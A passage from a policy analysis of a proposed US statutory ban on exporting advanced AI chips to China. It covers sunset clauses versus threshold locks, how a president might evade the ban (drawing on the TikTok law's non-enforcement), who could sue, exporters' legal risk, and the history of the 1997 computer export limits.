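These numbers are rough. Using Nvidia's 4-bit speeds would give higher ones, and Rubin Ultra gets much of its lead from having four large dies in a package where Rubin has two. Nvidia may also miss its dates. But the gap clearly grows over time. When BIS opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, the B200 was a little more than twice as powerful as the H200. If an 18-month period ended in June 2028, Nvidia's best chip on the market would have more than 17 times the H200's TPP. After 24 or 30 months, Nvidia's best chip would probably be a Feynman, and the gap would be even wider.

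Supporters of the ban want this gap, because a fixed limit becomes stricter every year relative to what American companies can buy, without another vote. Opponents can use the same figures to argue that the ban ends up covering old products. In June 2028 a B200 would have about 13 per cent of the TPP of a Rubin Ultra, close to the H200's roughly 12 per cent of the TPP of a Rubin. An official who thought in late 2026 that the H200 was far enough behind to sell would therefore have to explain in 2028 why the B200 was not.

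Comparing each chip with Nvidia's best is only one way to judge it. For Chinese buyers, the useful comparison is with Chinese chips, because a B200 can do the same work in 2028 as it did in 2024 and they would be adding it to what they already have. In September 2025, Huawei announced plans for an Ascend 960 in late 2027 and an Ascend 970 in late 2028. Their promised speeds work out to a TPP of about 16,000 for the 960, close to the H200's, and 32,000 for the 970, not far below the B200's.

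If Huawei kept to that schedule, an 18-month period would end before China had its own chip in the B200's class, and a 30-month period would end afterwards. Having such a chip on the market would weaken the case for the limit, since ECRA discourages unilateral controls on goods that are widely sold abroad. But Huawei would also have to make the chips in quantity, and Khawam describes its products as far behind Nvidia's in both manufacturing scale and performance. Chinese companies have asked for millions of American chips, so a few thousand Ascend 970s would meet little of their demand.

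### What companies and buyers can do with a date

Chinese companies have a reason to take delivery of H200s before the bill becomes law, because the June text would cancel their suppliers' existing licences on the day of enactment. But stockpiling requires a willing seller and Beijing's permission as well as a licence, and Nvidia had stopped shipping by mid-November. Buyers cannot legally stockpile the B200 because BIS has not opened sales of it.

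During the ban, a buyer can purchase older American chips under licence, buy Chinese ones, rent computing power abroad within whatever limits apply, or wait. Waiting has worked before. In 2025 Beijing told companies not to buy the H20, and within months Trump had approved the much better H200. Beijing then told its large technology companies to pause their orders again. McGuire, whom Khawam quotes, thought the refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic".

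A published end date makes waiting easier to justify. A company that wants the computing power of 10,000 H200s could get it from about 4,400 B200s, which would take up less space and need less cabling. If its managers thought they could buy B200s in July 2028, they might put off a large H200 order in late 2027. Waiting would be harder to justify in early 2027, because the company would lose 18 months in a fast-moving industry. Chinese developers are already short of computing power. Khawam reports that this was the main reason Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20 per cent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years.

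A lock gives buyers less reason to wait. They would know the earliest date BIS could change the limits, but not whether it would or what the new limits would be.

Nvidia would have a similar problem. It takes years to design a chip and must order factory capacity many months ahead. With a sunset in June 2028, it could plan to have Blackwell chips ready for Chinese customers that summer, at the risk of Congress renewing the ban or the president leaving BIS's policy unchanged. With a lock, it could not design a chip for the Chinese market with any confidence, since the new limits might be set at any level. Lobbying is probably its most valuable option under either design. Khawam estimates that the market the ban closes to Nvidia and AMD is worth tens of billions of dollars as new generations of chips appear.

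In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying effort that kept the GAIN AI Act out of a defense bill. The Senate had passed the measure, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. The Business Times reports that this year's bills had been in preparation for months and could go into the defense bill only after Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed in early December. Lawmakers of both parties were angry with Huang at the time.

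With a sunset, supporters would have to get a renewal past the same committee chair, perhaps without a scandal to help them, and the chipmakers would have to block it only once. With a lock, the chipmakers would have to persuade Congress to repeal the ban or persuade the executive to raise the limits. Persuading the executive would be much easier, but only after the lock ended.

### What expiry dates do to a law

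Lawyers and political scientists have studied sunset clauses mostly in taxation, surveillance and welfare. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen describes an expiry date as a way to split one decision into stages. Legislators act now on poor information, and a later legislature decides again when it knows more. Gersen finds this most useful for newly recognised risks, where the first response is likely to be too strong or too weak and a permanent law would preserve the mistake.

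AI chips fit that description fairly well. In 2026 nobody knows how quickly Huawei will increase production, how much computing power the next generation of models will need, or whether export limits will still slow a country that can rent chips abroad. A second decision in 2028 could take the answers into account.

But Congress would also need evidence of what China would do with Blackwell chips, and a ban produces little of it. If no Chinese company can buy one, Congress mostly learns how China manages without them. Congress would learn more from notices about H200 sales, since each one describes a buyer and the conditions on its licence.

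The timing of reports matters too. The June text requires the Defense Secretary to report on how the Chinese military uses AI within 180 days of enactment and then once a year. If enactment came on 22 December 2026, the first report would be due on 20 June 2027 and the second on 20 June 2028, two days before an 18-month sunset. If Congress voted in December 2027, it would have only one report, written six months into the ban.

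Rebecca Kysar, another legal scholar, doubts that legislatures make good use of these second decisions. In *Lasting Legislation* (2011), Kysar argues against a general preference for temporary laws because renewals give interest groups and politicians regular occasions to bargain over the same provision, and leave people who have to plan around the law unsure whether it will last. Both concerns apply to chips. Nvidia would have a lot of money at stake in every renewal vote, and undecided members of Congress could expect a lot of lobbying.

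Congress has renewed some temporary laws and let others lapse. It enacted a temporary research tax credit for companies in 1981, renewed it more than a dozen times and made it permanent in 2015. In 1994 it banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and it let the ban lapse in 2004. The companies that benefited from the tax credit kept asking for renewal, while the weapons ban had well-organised opponents who only needed to prevent a vote. A temporary chip ban would be more like the weapons ban in this respect, although it would also have organised supporters, including national security groups and some AI developers.

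In many temporary programmes, the expiry date strengthens Congress. An agency that wants to keep a surveillance power, for example, has to ask Congress to renew it, answer questions and perhaps accept new limits. The expiry of a chip ban would weaken Congress, because it would give the executive more freedom. A president who wanted to allow chip sales would have no reason to ask for a renewal or help Congress prepare one, and could veto any renewal that passed. Supporters would then need two-thirds of both chambers to keep a ban that they had first passed with ordinary majorities.

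A lapse matters much less if the president agrees with the ban. The Export Administration Act, ECRA's predecessor, lapsed in August 2001, and presidents kept the controls in force under emergency powers until 2018. A president who opposed Blackwell sales in 2028 could keep blocking them more easily, because ECRA has no expiry date and BIS would only have to keep refusing licences. A sunset on a chip export ban therefore mainly limits how long Congress can restrain a president who opposes the ban.

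### How long a ban should last

One argument for a short ban is that the technology changes quickly. A limit that seems sensible in December 2026 may look arbitrary after two more generations of chips, and a known end date forces Congress to look at it again. Opponents also give up less under a short ban, which may explain why the Senate's negotiators settled on 18 months. Mast's original bill of December 2025 had already included an 18-month lock.

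The ban's weakness is that 18 months is short compared with the projects it is meant to influence. Chip factories and the largest data centres take several years to build. A Chinese company that expects the ban to end in 2028 can keep its software compatible with Nvidia's chips, buy what it can in the meantime and lose less than one might expect from the ban's length. The sunset date would also fall during the term of the president whose decisions led Congress to act. If the final text contains an 18-month sunset from enactment, Trump could leave the ban alone until June 2028 and then lift it by rule with seven months left in his term.

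A ban of 30 months or more would avoid that, and it would let a new president and a new Congress decide together. Buyers would find it harder to wait for the ban to end, and Nvidia could stop reserving capacity for a market that might reopen. But the limits would be further out of date by the end. A 30-month ban enacted in December 2026 would still be in force when Huawei's Ascend 970 is due to be on sale, and BIS would have to refuse exports of American chips no better than those a Chinese customer could buy at home. A long fixed period makes most sense with some way to adjust the limits before it ends, which neither the SAFE Chips Act's freeze nor the June text's lock offers.

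The case for an open-ended ban rests on the view that the threat will last. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a Washington think tank that endorsed S. 4456, wrote that America's cutting-edge chips "must never" power the systems it fears. On that view, an expiry date makes little sense because the rivalry with China will not end in 2028. An open-ended ban is also the more cautious default, because the strongest chips remain barred from export if Congress is deadlocked or busy with something else. Its drawback is that a mistake lasts as long as the ban does, unless someone can correct it.

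A threshold lock is a compromise between these positions, and probably a better one than a sunset if Congress distrusts the current president more than the office itself. It keeps the ban in place while people disagree and lets officials correct the thresholds later. Congress could strengthen the June text's version by, for example, limiting how far BIS may raise the thresholds in any one year, or requiring the updated strategy on a fixed date whether or not BIS plans a change. It could also define the limit as a share of the best American chip's performance, which would keep the limit from falling further behind. Supporters of tight controls would dislike that, because the limit would loosen automatically each time Nvidia launched a better chip.

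Congress can fix a ban's definition for a set period and also give the ban an expiry date, as the RESTRICT Act does. If that bill had become law on 22 December 2026, BIS could have revised the definition from December 2028, and the ban would have ended in December 2031. The next president would have had nearly three years to change the limits, and Congress would have had until the ban expired, in that president's third year, to decide whether to keep them.

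## What it takes to undo or evade a statute

A president who wants to allow sales of Blackwell chips to China despite a statutory ban can ask Congress to repeal the ban or look for ways around it. Repeal is hard to get, and evasion can be much easier, as the executive branch's handling of a 2024 law on TikTok shows.

### Rescinding a rule and repealing a law

BIS can remove its own chip rules by publishing a notice, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule. Every official whose agreement it needs works for the president.

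Repealing a statute takes a majority of the House and, in practice, 60 of the 100 senators. The Constitution requires only a majority in the Senate, but the Senate's rules let opponents of most bills prolong debate until three-fifths of all senators vote to end it. Both chambers must pass the same text, and then the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto.

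These hurdles keep a ban in place whether or not it still makes sense. Suppose that in 2030 Huawei is selling large numbers of a chip better than the B200, and the president, BIS and 58 senators agree that refusing B200 licences no longer serves a purpose. BIS could raise a limit in its own rule within days. If the limit were in a statute with no procedure for changing it, the other 42 senators could keep it in force. Some might still believe in the ban, some might want a concession on another issue, and some might not want to cast a vote that looks friendly to China. Khawam calls this "legislative inertia". The threshold lock in the June 2026 House text reduces the problem, because BIS could raise the limits itself after 24 months.

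Congress can cancel an agency's rule more quickly than it can repeal a law. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, it can cancel a recent rule by a joint resolution that senators cannot filibuster. ECRA's list of exemptions does not include that act, so simple majorities could apparently have voted to cancel the January 2026 rule on the H200, though the president could have vetoed the resolution.

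### Weakening a ban that stays in force

Many export bans include a waiver. Khawam cites section 40 of the Arms Export Control Act, which prohibits arms exports to state sponsors of terrorism. The president can waive the prohibition after notifying Congress and finding that a sale is "essential to the national security interests of the United States". A president who uses such a waiver at least has to defend the decision in public. The June text has no waiver for restricted chips, so an administration that wanted to sell them would have to look for another provision that could be read to allow it.

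A statute's definitions can leave room to evade it. The U.S. House text excludes chips "not designed or marketed for use in a data center", however powerful they are. Nvidia sells one Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000, in a workstation edition and a server edition. The card's memory bandwidth of about 1,800 gigabytes per second is above the Act's threshold for covered chips. BIS could decide that the workstation edition falls under the exclusion and license it for China without notifying Congress, even if BIS expected buyers to put thousands of the cards into servers.

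Certifications give officials another opening. According to Senator Banks's summary of the final bill, which WBIW printed, the Commerce Department must certify that a sale of less advanced chips will not:

- undermine American supply or divert global factory capacity;
- violate "existing end-user or use controls"; or
- make it easier for unauthorised parties to use the chips remotely.

This list is closer to the conditions in BIS's January rule than to the June text, which also required certifications about military support and the American lead in computing power. If the summary follows the bill's wording, the reference to existing controls is a weak point, because BIS writes most of those controls. BIS could loosen one by rule and then truthfully certify that a sale did not violate it.

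An official could also sign a false certification. The committees could question the official, but the licence would remain valid unless BIS revoked it, Congress passed a law or a court intervened. Slow certification, by contrast, would tighten the controls, because BIS cannot issue a licence until the certification is done. Delay would weaken them only where officials owe Congress something that supports the controls, such as the annual report on the Chinese military's use of AI.

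A ban on licences also does not stop smugglers, who never apply for them. To catch smugglers, BIS needs people who can visit data centres and trace shipments through shell companies. In early 2025 it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. An administration that disliked a ban could leave such posts empty or assign investigators to other work. Congress can give BIS more money but cannot choose which cases it pursues.

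A president can also sign a bill and object to parts of it in a signing statement, which does not change the law but shows officials how the president wants them to read it. In August 2017 Trump signed a law on sanctions against Russia that required him to notify Congress and wait before easing them. He called parts of the law unconstitutional in his signing statement but said he expected to honour the waiting periods. In a similar statement on the defense bill, the president could call the chip ban advisory or claim a right to depart from it during negotiations with China, which would be an early warning of how BIS might behave.

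### The TikTok law

In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, by 360–58 in the House. It barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok in the United States unless TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold the American business by 19 January 2025. The president could extend the deadline once, by 90 days, if a sale was already in progress, as Lawfare explains. A company that broke the law risked a fine of $5,000 for each user.

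On 17 January 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected TikTok's free-speech challenge in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. By then the TikTok law had most of what supporters of a statutory chip ban hope for: a large bipartisan majority, a clear prohibition, a fixed date, heavy penalties and a Supreme Court win.

The executive branch did not enforce it. The Biden administration announced on 16 January that it would leave the matter to its successor. Trump then suspended enforcement five times, on dates set out in the White House's *Executive Order 14352* (2025):

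| Date of order | Enforcement suspended until |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

In the first order, the White House's *Application of Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok*, Trump complained of the "unfortunate timing" of the law, which took effect one day before he took office, and said he needed time to negotiate. He did not use the extension Congress had provided. Together the orders covered about a year, four times as long as the law allowed.

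The Justice Department gave its legal reasons in letters to ten companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Tony Tan, a software engineer and Google shareholder, obtained the letters through a Freedom of Information Act request, according to Engadget's *Here are the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok*. Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote that the president had determined that an "abrupt shutdown" of TikTok would interfere with his duties in national security and foreign affairs, and that the law was therefore "properly read not to infringe upon" those powers. In some letters, the department also said it was "irrevocably relinquishing" its claims against the companies.

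The law professor Alan Rozenshtein had defended the TikTok law from the start. In *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (2025), he points out that courts may read a statute to avoid a constitutional problem only when it is ambiguous, and this one was not. In his view, the Justice Department was vetoing the law after the fact.

In September 2025 Trump determined that a planned TikTok joint venture would count as the "qualified divestiture" the law required, and the deal closed on 22 January 2026, a day before the last suspension ran out. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi firm MGX took 45 per cent between them, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent and licenses TikTok's recommendation algorithm to the venture. The licence is hard to reconcile with the statute, which prohibits "cooperation with respect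 to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" between the two sides. According to the president's order, the venture will control the algorithm, and "trusted security partners" will retrain and monitor it.

ByteDance gave up majority ownership of a very valuable business, which it probably would not have done without the law's threat of a ban. But the president decided when the law applied and what counted as complying with it, and he used it as leverage in talks with Beijing.

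Congress did little to stop President Trump from delaying enforcement of the TikTok ban. According to *Lessons Learned From the TikTok Saga* (Rozenshtein, 2025), it held no hearings or investigations into whether the delays were lawful, and only a few members objected. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, had called for more time.

A chip ban would be harder to defy openly than the TikTok law. About 170 million Americans used TikTok and would have noticed its disappearance, while few voters would miss Nvidia's sales to China. The administration could keep TikTok running by doing nothing, but an exporter needs a licence to sell B200s lawfully, so under the June text an official would have to sign a document that the statute forbids. That text defines a restricted chip as a kind of covered chip, so BIS would also have to notify Congress 30 days in advance or break a further requirement.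 The House Foreign Affairs Committee has published BIS's licence records once before, so a secret sale might not stay secret for long.

Instead of issuing a licence, the administration could write to Nvidia, as it wrote to Apple and Google, and promise not to prosecute exports made without one, but Nvidia would then have only the letter to rely on.

### The president's powers and Congress's

A president who licensed a banned chip would probably use an argument like the one in Bondi's letters. The president could argue that chip sales are part of negotiations with China, that the Constitution puts the president in charge of diplomacy, and that a ban with no waiver takes away something the president could offer. Khawam recounts that David Sacks replied "Correct" to a social media post that called the AI OVERWATCH Act an assault on presidential authority.

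Supporters of the ban start from Congress's power over foreign commerce. *An Authority to License Illegal Conduct*, published in Jack Goldsmith and Bob Bauer's newsletter Executive Functions, takes the same view of the TikTok law. It says it is hard to see how that law burdened any presidential power and calls it "obvious" that Congress could pass it. The constitutional case for a chip ban is at least as strong, because exporting chips to China is literally foreign commerce.

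The leading precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do so. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion set out the test courts still use. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, and at its "lowest ebb" when the action goes against the will of Congress. In that last case, the president can win only if the Constitution gives the power to the president alone.

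Codifying chip controls changes the president's constitutional position as well as the licensing rules. When BIS licenses an H200 today, it acts with authority Congress granted under ECRA. If Congress banned B200 exports and BIS licensed one anyway, the executive branch would be acting against a law Congress passed, which is where the president's constitutional power is weakest.

*United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936) offers little help to a president who wants to allow an export that Congress has forbidden. Defenders of presidential power often cite the case, in which the Court described the president as the "sole organ" of the nation in foreign relations. But it concerned an arms embargo that Congress had authorised, and the question was whether Congress had delegated too much power.

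A president's power is weakest when he acts against a statute, but he can still win in court. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace in their passports. Presidents of both parties had refused to apply it because the United States took no position on who had sovereignty over the city. The Court sided with the president because only the president can recognise foreign states and governments.

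As Rozenshtein notes, the Court confined its ruling on exclusive presidential power to the recognition of foreign governments and did not question Congress's "substantial powers" in foreign affairs. Refusing a chip licence does not require the president to recognise or reject any government. Mast's first bill came closer to requiring this with its clause on Venezuela under Maduro, which the later versions dropped.

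Congress has also banned exports before. Besides the prohibition in section 40, Khawam points to a 1998 law that reclassified commercial satellites as defence articles and moved control of their export from the Commerce Department to the State Department, after concerns about technology transfers to China. The Cuba embargo is another example. This long practice makes it difficult to argue that Congress is intruding on something presidents have always controlled, though it does not prove that a law is constitutional.

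On the merits, a court would probably uphold a ban on exporting top AI chips to China. An administration would be safer reading the statute narrowly than defying it, because judges often defer to the executive's factual judgements about national security.

### Who could sue

A court can settle the question only if someone with standing sues. Standing requires a concrete injury to the plaintiff that the challenged conduct caused and that a ruling would probably remedy. Fear that B200s will strengthen the Chinese military is not enough, because the Supreme Court does not grant standing for a concern that the general public shares.

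Companies would have a better chance. An American cloud provider could argue that Nvidia had sent China B200s it was waiting for, but it would have to show that it would otherwise have received them. An AI developer could argue that the sale helped a Chinese competitor. The best plaintiff might be AMD, if BIS refused it a licence under the ban while granting one to Nvidia. But all these companies depend on Nvidia's supplies or BIS's goodwill, so they would have good reasons not to sue.

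The lawsuit over the TikTok deal illustrates the problem. Tan and another engineer, who own shares in Alphabet and Meta, filed it in March 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. They argue that the deal was unlawful and helped a competitor of those companies. A former ByteDance employee who lost his job joined them later. Alphabet and Meta are not parties to the suit. The government replied that shareholders cannot sue over a company's losses, that a third party had dismissed the employee, and that the plaintiffs had missed a 90-day deadline. In July the court left those objections for a later panel to decide, and by mid-November it had not ruled.

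ECRA excludes claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, so someone challenging a chip licence would have to argue that BIS had acted "ultra vires", or beyond its legal powers. Such claims rarely succeed, and the Supreme Court compared them to a "Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). The challenger must show that the agency violated a specific prohibition in a statute. The instruction to "deny all licenses" for restricted chips is specific enough that a licence for a B200 could plausibly be challenged this way. A doubtful certification for an H200 would be much harder to challenge, because the dispute would be about officials' judgement.

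Another obstacle is sovereign immunity, the rule that no one can sue the government without its consent. Congress consented to most suits against agencies in section 702 of the Administrative Procedure Act, but that is one of the sections ECRA excludes. A plaintiff would probably have to rely on an older doctrine that lets courts stop individual officials who exceed their powers.

If the administration declined to prosecute unlicensed exports, challenging that decision in court would be even harder. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Texas* (2023) that two states had no standing to demand that the federal government arrest more people under immigration law. Private plaintiffs who try to force the prosecution of someone else usually fail for the same reason.

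Individual members of Congress would also have trouble suing. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), six members challenged a law that let the president cancel individual spending items. The Court held that they had no standing, because the loss of power they alleged fell on Congress as a whole. A member who voted for the chip ban would face the same objection.

The full House or Senate might do better in court, especially if BIS had withheld a notice that the law required. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington allowed the House to sue to enforce a subpoena. But a chamber normally has to authorise such a suit by majority vote, and the president's party may hold that majority. The chips could also reach China before a court ruled, and no American court could then order them back.

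### What an exporter risks

The threat of later prosecution does not depend on anyone having standing. ECRA has no limitation period of its own, so the general five-year federal limit applies to criminal charges and civil penalties. If Nvidia illegally shipped B200s to China on 1 July 2027, the government could bring a case until 1 July 2032, more than three years into the next presidency. Congress doubled the limit to ten years for sanctions violations in the same April 2024 package as the TikTok law, but not for ECRA violations.

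A wilful violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty is about $375,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper sales to China in one quarter of 2026, and the civil penalty for an unlawful shipment of that value could reach $4.8 billion. BIS can also bar a company from exporting, which for Nvidia would be far worse than a fine.

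An exporter's exposure to this risk would depend on what the government had given it. The June text's ban requires BIS to deny licences but does not address exporters directly, whereas the TikTok law did address app stores directly. A company with a BIS licence could therefore say that it had complied with the law. A later administration could argue that the licence was void because BIS had no power to issue it, but courts are reluctant to punish people for doing what the responsible officials told them was legal. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), for example, the Supreme Court threw out convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer a state commission's questions after the commission told them they could. Prosecutors would also struggle to show that a company with a licence had broken the law wilfully. A company that had lied in its application would lose this protection.

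A letter promising not to prosecute offers limited protection. Rozenshtein doubts that the TikTok letters would bind a future administration, even those in which the government purports to give up its claims permanently. The earliest TikTok violations date from 19 January 2025, so the next administration will have about a year to pursue them before the statute of limitations expires.

A friendly administration could offer a company more than a letter. BIS could settle with the company for a small sum, which would be harder for a successor to reopen. The president could also pardon the company before it is charged. Trump pardoned a company, the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, in 2025. A pardon would remove the criminal risk but might not cancel civil penalties, and it could not cover future exports.

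The companies that served TikTok had very little protection against fines that, by Rozenshtein's calculation, could have totaled about $850 billion. Oracle and Akamai, which hosted the app, cut it off for about half a day and then restored it on 19 January, before Trump took office. Apple and Google waited a few weeks, until they had letters from the Justice Department, before restoring it. Rozenshtein had expected them to demand more, such as a formal certification to Congress, even a false one, that TikTok had been sold.

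Nvidia might be more careful than Apple and Google, which were continuing an existing service and could stop at any time. A chip exporter would be starting a new trade in goods it could not take back, and its executives could go to prison for breaking the law. It would probably insist on a licence, so a BIS official would have to decide whether to sign one.

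## Earlier technology controls that Congress wrote into law

In the late 1990s Congress passed laws on three kinds of trade that the executive branch had until then controlled by rule: exports of fast computers, exports of commercial satellites, and nearly all business with Cuba. Presidents changed the computer limits within a few years and the Cuba rules many times, but satellites remained for 16 years under the controls Congress had chosen. Most of the difference comes from what each law allowed the executive to do afterwards.

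### The computer limit of 1997

In the 1990s, the export rules rated a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like TPP, MTOPS was calculated with a formula rather than by testing the machine.

The Clinton administration relaxed the computer rules in January 1996 and sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Companies could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers there without a licence, but only up to 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers. They had to judge for themselves which kind of buyer they had. Congress's audit agency, GAO (1998), reported that exporters had illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary later paid an $8.5 million fine. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report by Congress's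 research service, states that a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems sold another machine to a Chinese military research institute.

Congress responded in the defense act for fiscal year 1998, which became law on 18 November 1997. The U.S. Code sets out the procedure:

- An exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country.
- Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Defense, Energy and State departments and the arms control agency.
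- If any one of these agencies, or Commerce itself, objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Otherwise the sale could go ahead.
- After delivery, Commerce had to check on every such computer.

The president could raise the limit without congressional approval by sending Congress a report and waiting for a set period, initially 180 days. The report had to cover the supply of similar computers from other countries, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security.

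The list of countries was harder to change. The president had to wait 120 days to remove a country, and could never remove a nuclear-weapon state outside NATO, which meant China and Russia.

### Six limits in under five years

| Limit (MTOPS) | Report to Congress | In force from | Wait | Ordinary chips of late 2000 needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | None; set by the act | November 1997 | | 0.3 |
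| 6,500 | 26 July 1999 | Late January 2000 | 180 days | 1.1 |
| 12,500 | Mid-February 2000 | 14 August 2000 | 180 days | 2.0 |
| 28,000 | 30 August 2000 | 26 February 2001 | 180 days | 4.6 |
| 85,000 | 19 January 2001 | 20 March 2001 | 60 days | 13.9 |
| 190,000 | 28 December 2001 | 5 March 2002 | 67 days | 31.1 |

The last column shows each limit divided by 6,100 MTOPS, the speed of a mass-market processor due in the autumn of 2000, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000).

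Ordinary desktop computers passed the original limit in less than two years. Apple began selling its Power Mac G4 at the end of August 1999, 21 months after the act became law, and advertised it with pictures of tanks because it was fast enough to fall under the controls. President Clinton had already asked for a higher limit that July because, according to the Federal Register (1999), computers of 6,500 MTOPS were so widely available that officials doubted they could control them. But the 180-day wait kept the old limit in place until January 2000. By 2004 most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, three to six times the 1997 limit. Without the president's power to raise the limit, exporters would have had to notify the government about nearly every new office computer they sent to China, and Commerce would have had to check on each one.

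Officials tried to allow for the 180-day wait by setting each limit above the speed of the machines that manufacturers expected to produce within six months. If computing speed doubles every 18 months, as a rule of thumb holds, it rises about 26 per cent in 180 days and 8 per cent in 60. In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days, but only for new reports.

The limit of 28,000 was therefore still subject to the old 180-day wait, and it took effect on 26 February 2001, according to the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). Clinton had sent Congress another report on his last full day in office, and under the shorter wait the limit rose to 85,000 on 20 March, 22 days after the limit of 28,000 took effect. The Commerce Department gives the March date in *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of its annual report on export controls.

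The delay harmed exporters less than these dates suggest. The act controlled when a company had to give notice, while Commerce's rules set the level above which it needed a licence. Clinton raised the licence level to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, with immediate effect. That December, a company could therefore sell a 20,000 MTOPS computer to China without a licence unless an agency objected, but it still had to give notice and wait ten days.

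Between 1997 and 2002 the limit rose 95-fold, doubling about every eight months. It rose much faster than chips were improving because officials also changed what they compared it with. The limit of 28,000 allowed for computers with eight processors, and the limit of 190,000 allowed for servers with 32.

### GAO's criticism of the measure and the reports

GAO concluded in December 2000 that the whole system of controls was ineffective because it applied to single machines. Anyone could link ordinary computers into a cluster, and some clusters built from commercially available parts already reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit Clinton had just announced. GAO also called MTOPS outdated because it depended mostly on a processor's clock rate and ignored how fast a computer fetched data from memory or exchanged it with other machines.

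The reports to Congress also had faults. The August 2000 report mentioned 22 military uses for computers up to the new limit, although a study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172. The report also did not explain how any of these uses would affect national security. GAO had already found that the July 1999 report did not fully meet the act's requirements.

The Bush administration's first report was no better. It justified the rise to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that ten named companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server that May, and that some of the others had no plans to. Commerce had relied on what the industry told it and had not done its own formal study of foreign supply.

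The agencies disagreed about whether this mattered. The State Department accepted some of GAO's criticisms but argued that buyers could build clusters anyway. The Defense Department had concluded in October 2001 that a cluster could not do everything a single powerful machine could. If Defense was right, the higher limit let China buy computers it would have struggled to build.

Every increase took effect despite these findings. Congress required the president to justify a change but attached no consequence to a poor justification. The AI OVERWATCH Act's strategy and certifications have a similar weakness.

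### A law that outlived its measure

Clinton wanted to end the computer controls altogether by January 2001 and recommended that the next administration ask Congress to repeal the act's requirements. The House rejected repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

The executive then replaced the measure of computer performance without a new law. McLoughlin and Fergusson thought in January 2006 that this might need Congress's approval, since the act referred to the old measure by name. The president sent Congress a report on 3 February, and on 24 April the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) switched to "adjusted peak performance". BIS explained in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that the old formula could overstate a computer's scientific ability by up to a factor of two, because it counted operations on short numbers. Cheap processors had become very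 good at these operations, which they used to handle sound and video.

The new measure counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. That suited nuclear simulations, but AI chips get most of their speed from operations on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A chip that could perform only operations on those smaller numbers would score zero. TPP works partly because BIS designed it in the 2020s with AI in mind, and there is no reason to think it will last longer than its predecessors. The June 2026 text of the AI OVERWATCH Act fixes the TPP formula in place, and BIS could not add another measure until the 24-month lock ended.

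Congress seems never to have repealed the computer provisions. A recent edition of the U.S. Code prints them without a repeal note, although Congress repealed most of the older export statute around them in 2018. The president sent Congress another report in June 2016, according to the Federal Register (2016). In July 2026, the export regulations still required reports after the delivery of certain computers to Tier 3 countries, according to the eCFR's *High performance computers*.

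### What the computer law cost

The direct cost was modest. Exporters proposed 938 sales between February 1998 and March 1999, most of which did not need a licence, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). In fiscal 2001 Commerce approved 32 computer licences worth $96.9 million, refused one worth $767,000, and returned another 39 applications, most often because no licence was needed. China bought only about 3 per cent of American exports of computers and components in 2004, though it might have bought more without controls.

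The requirement to check every delivered computer was more burdensome. Early on, GAO counted 104 checks that Commerce had completed and 286 exports it still had to verify, nearly two-thirds of them to China. In January 2002 the backlog was about 700 and included machines no longer advanced enough to control.

Part of that backlog came from a drafting choice. The 1997 act let the president raise the limit for notices but not the limit for checks, which it fixed at 2,000 MTOPS. Congress had to pass an amendment in October 1999 to link the two limits. Without the amendment, inspectors would soon have been visiting offices in China to check desktop computers.

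### Satellites on the munitions list

In February 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying an American communications satellite crashed just after take-off. Engineers from the satellite's maker, Loral, and its competitor Hughes helped review the failure. Critics accused the two companies of teaching China how to build better rockets, and therefore better missiles. The same year, President Clinton moved export control of the last commercial communications satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department.

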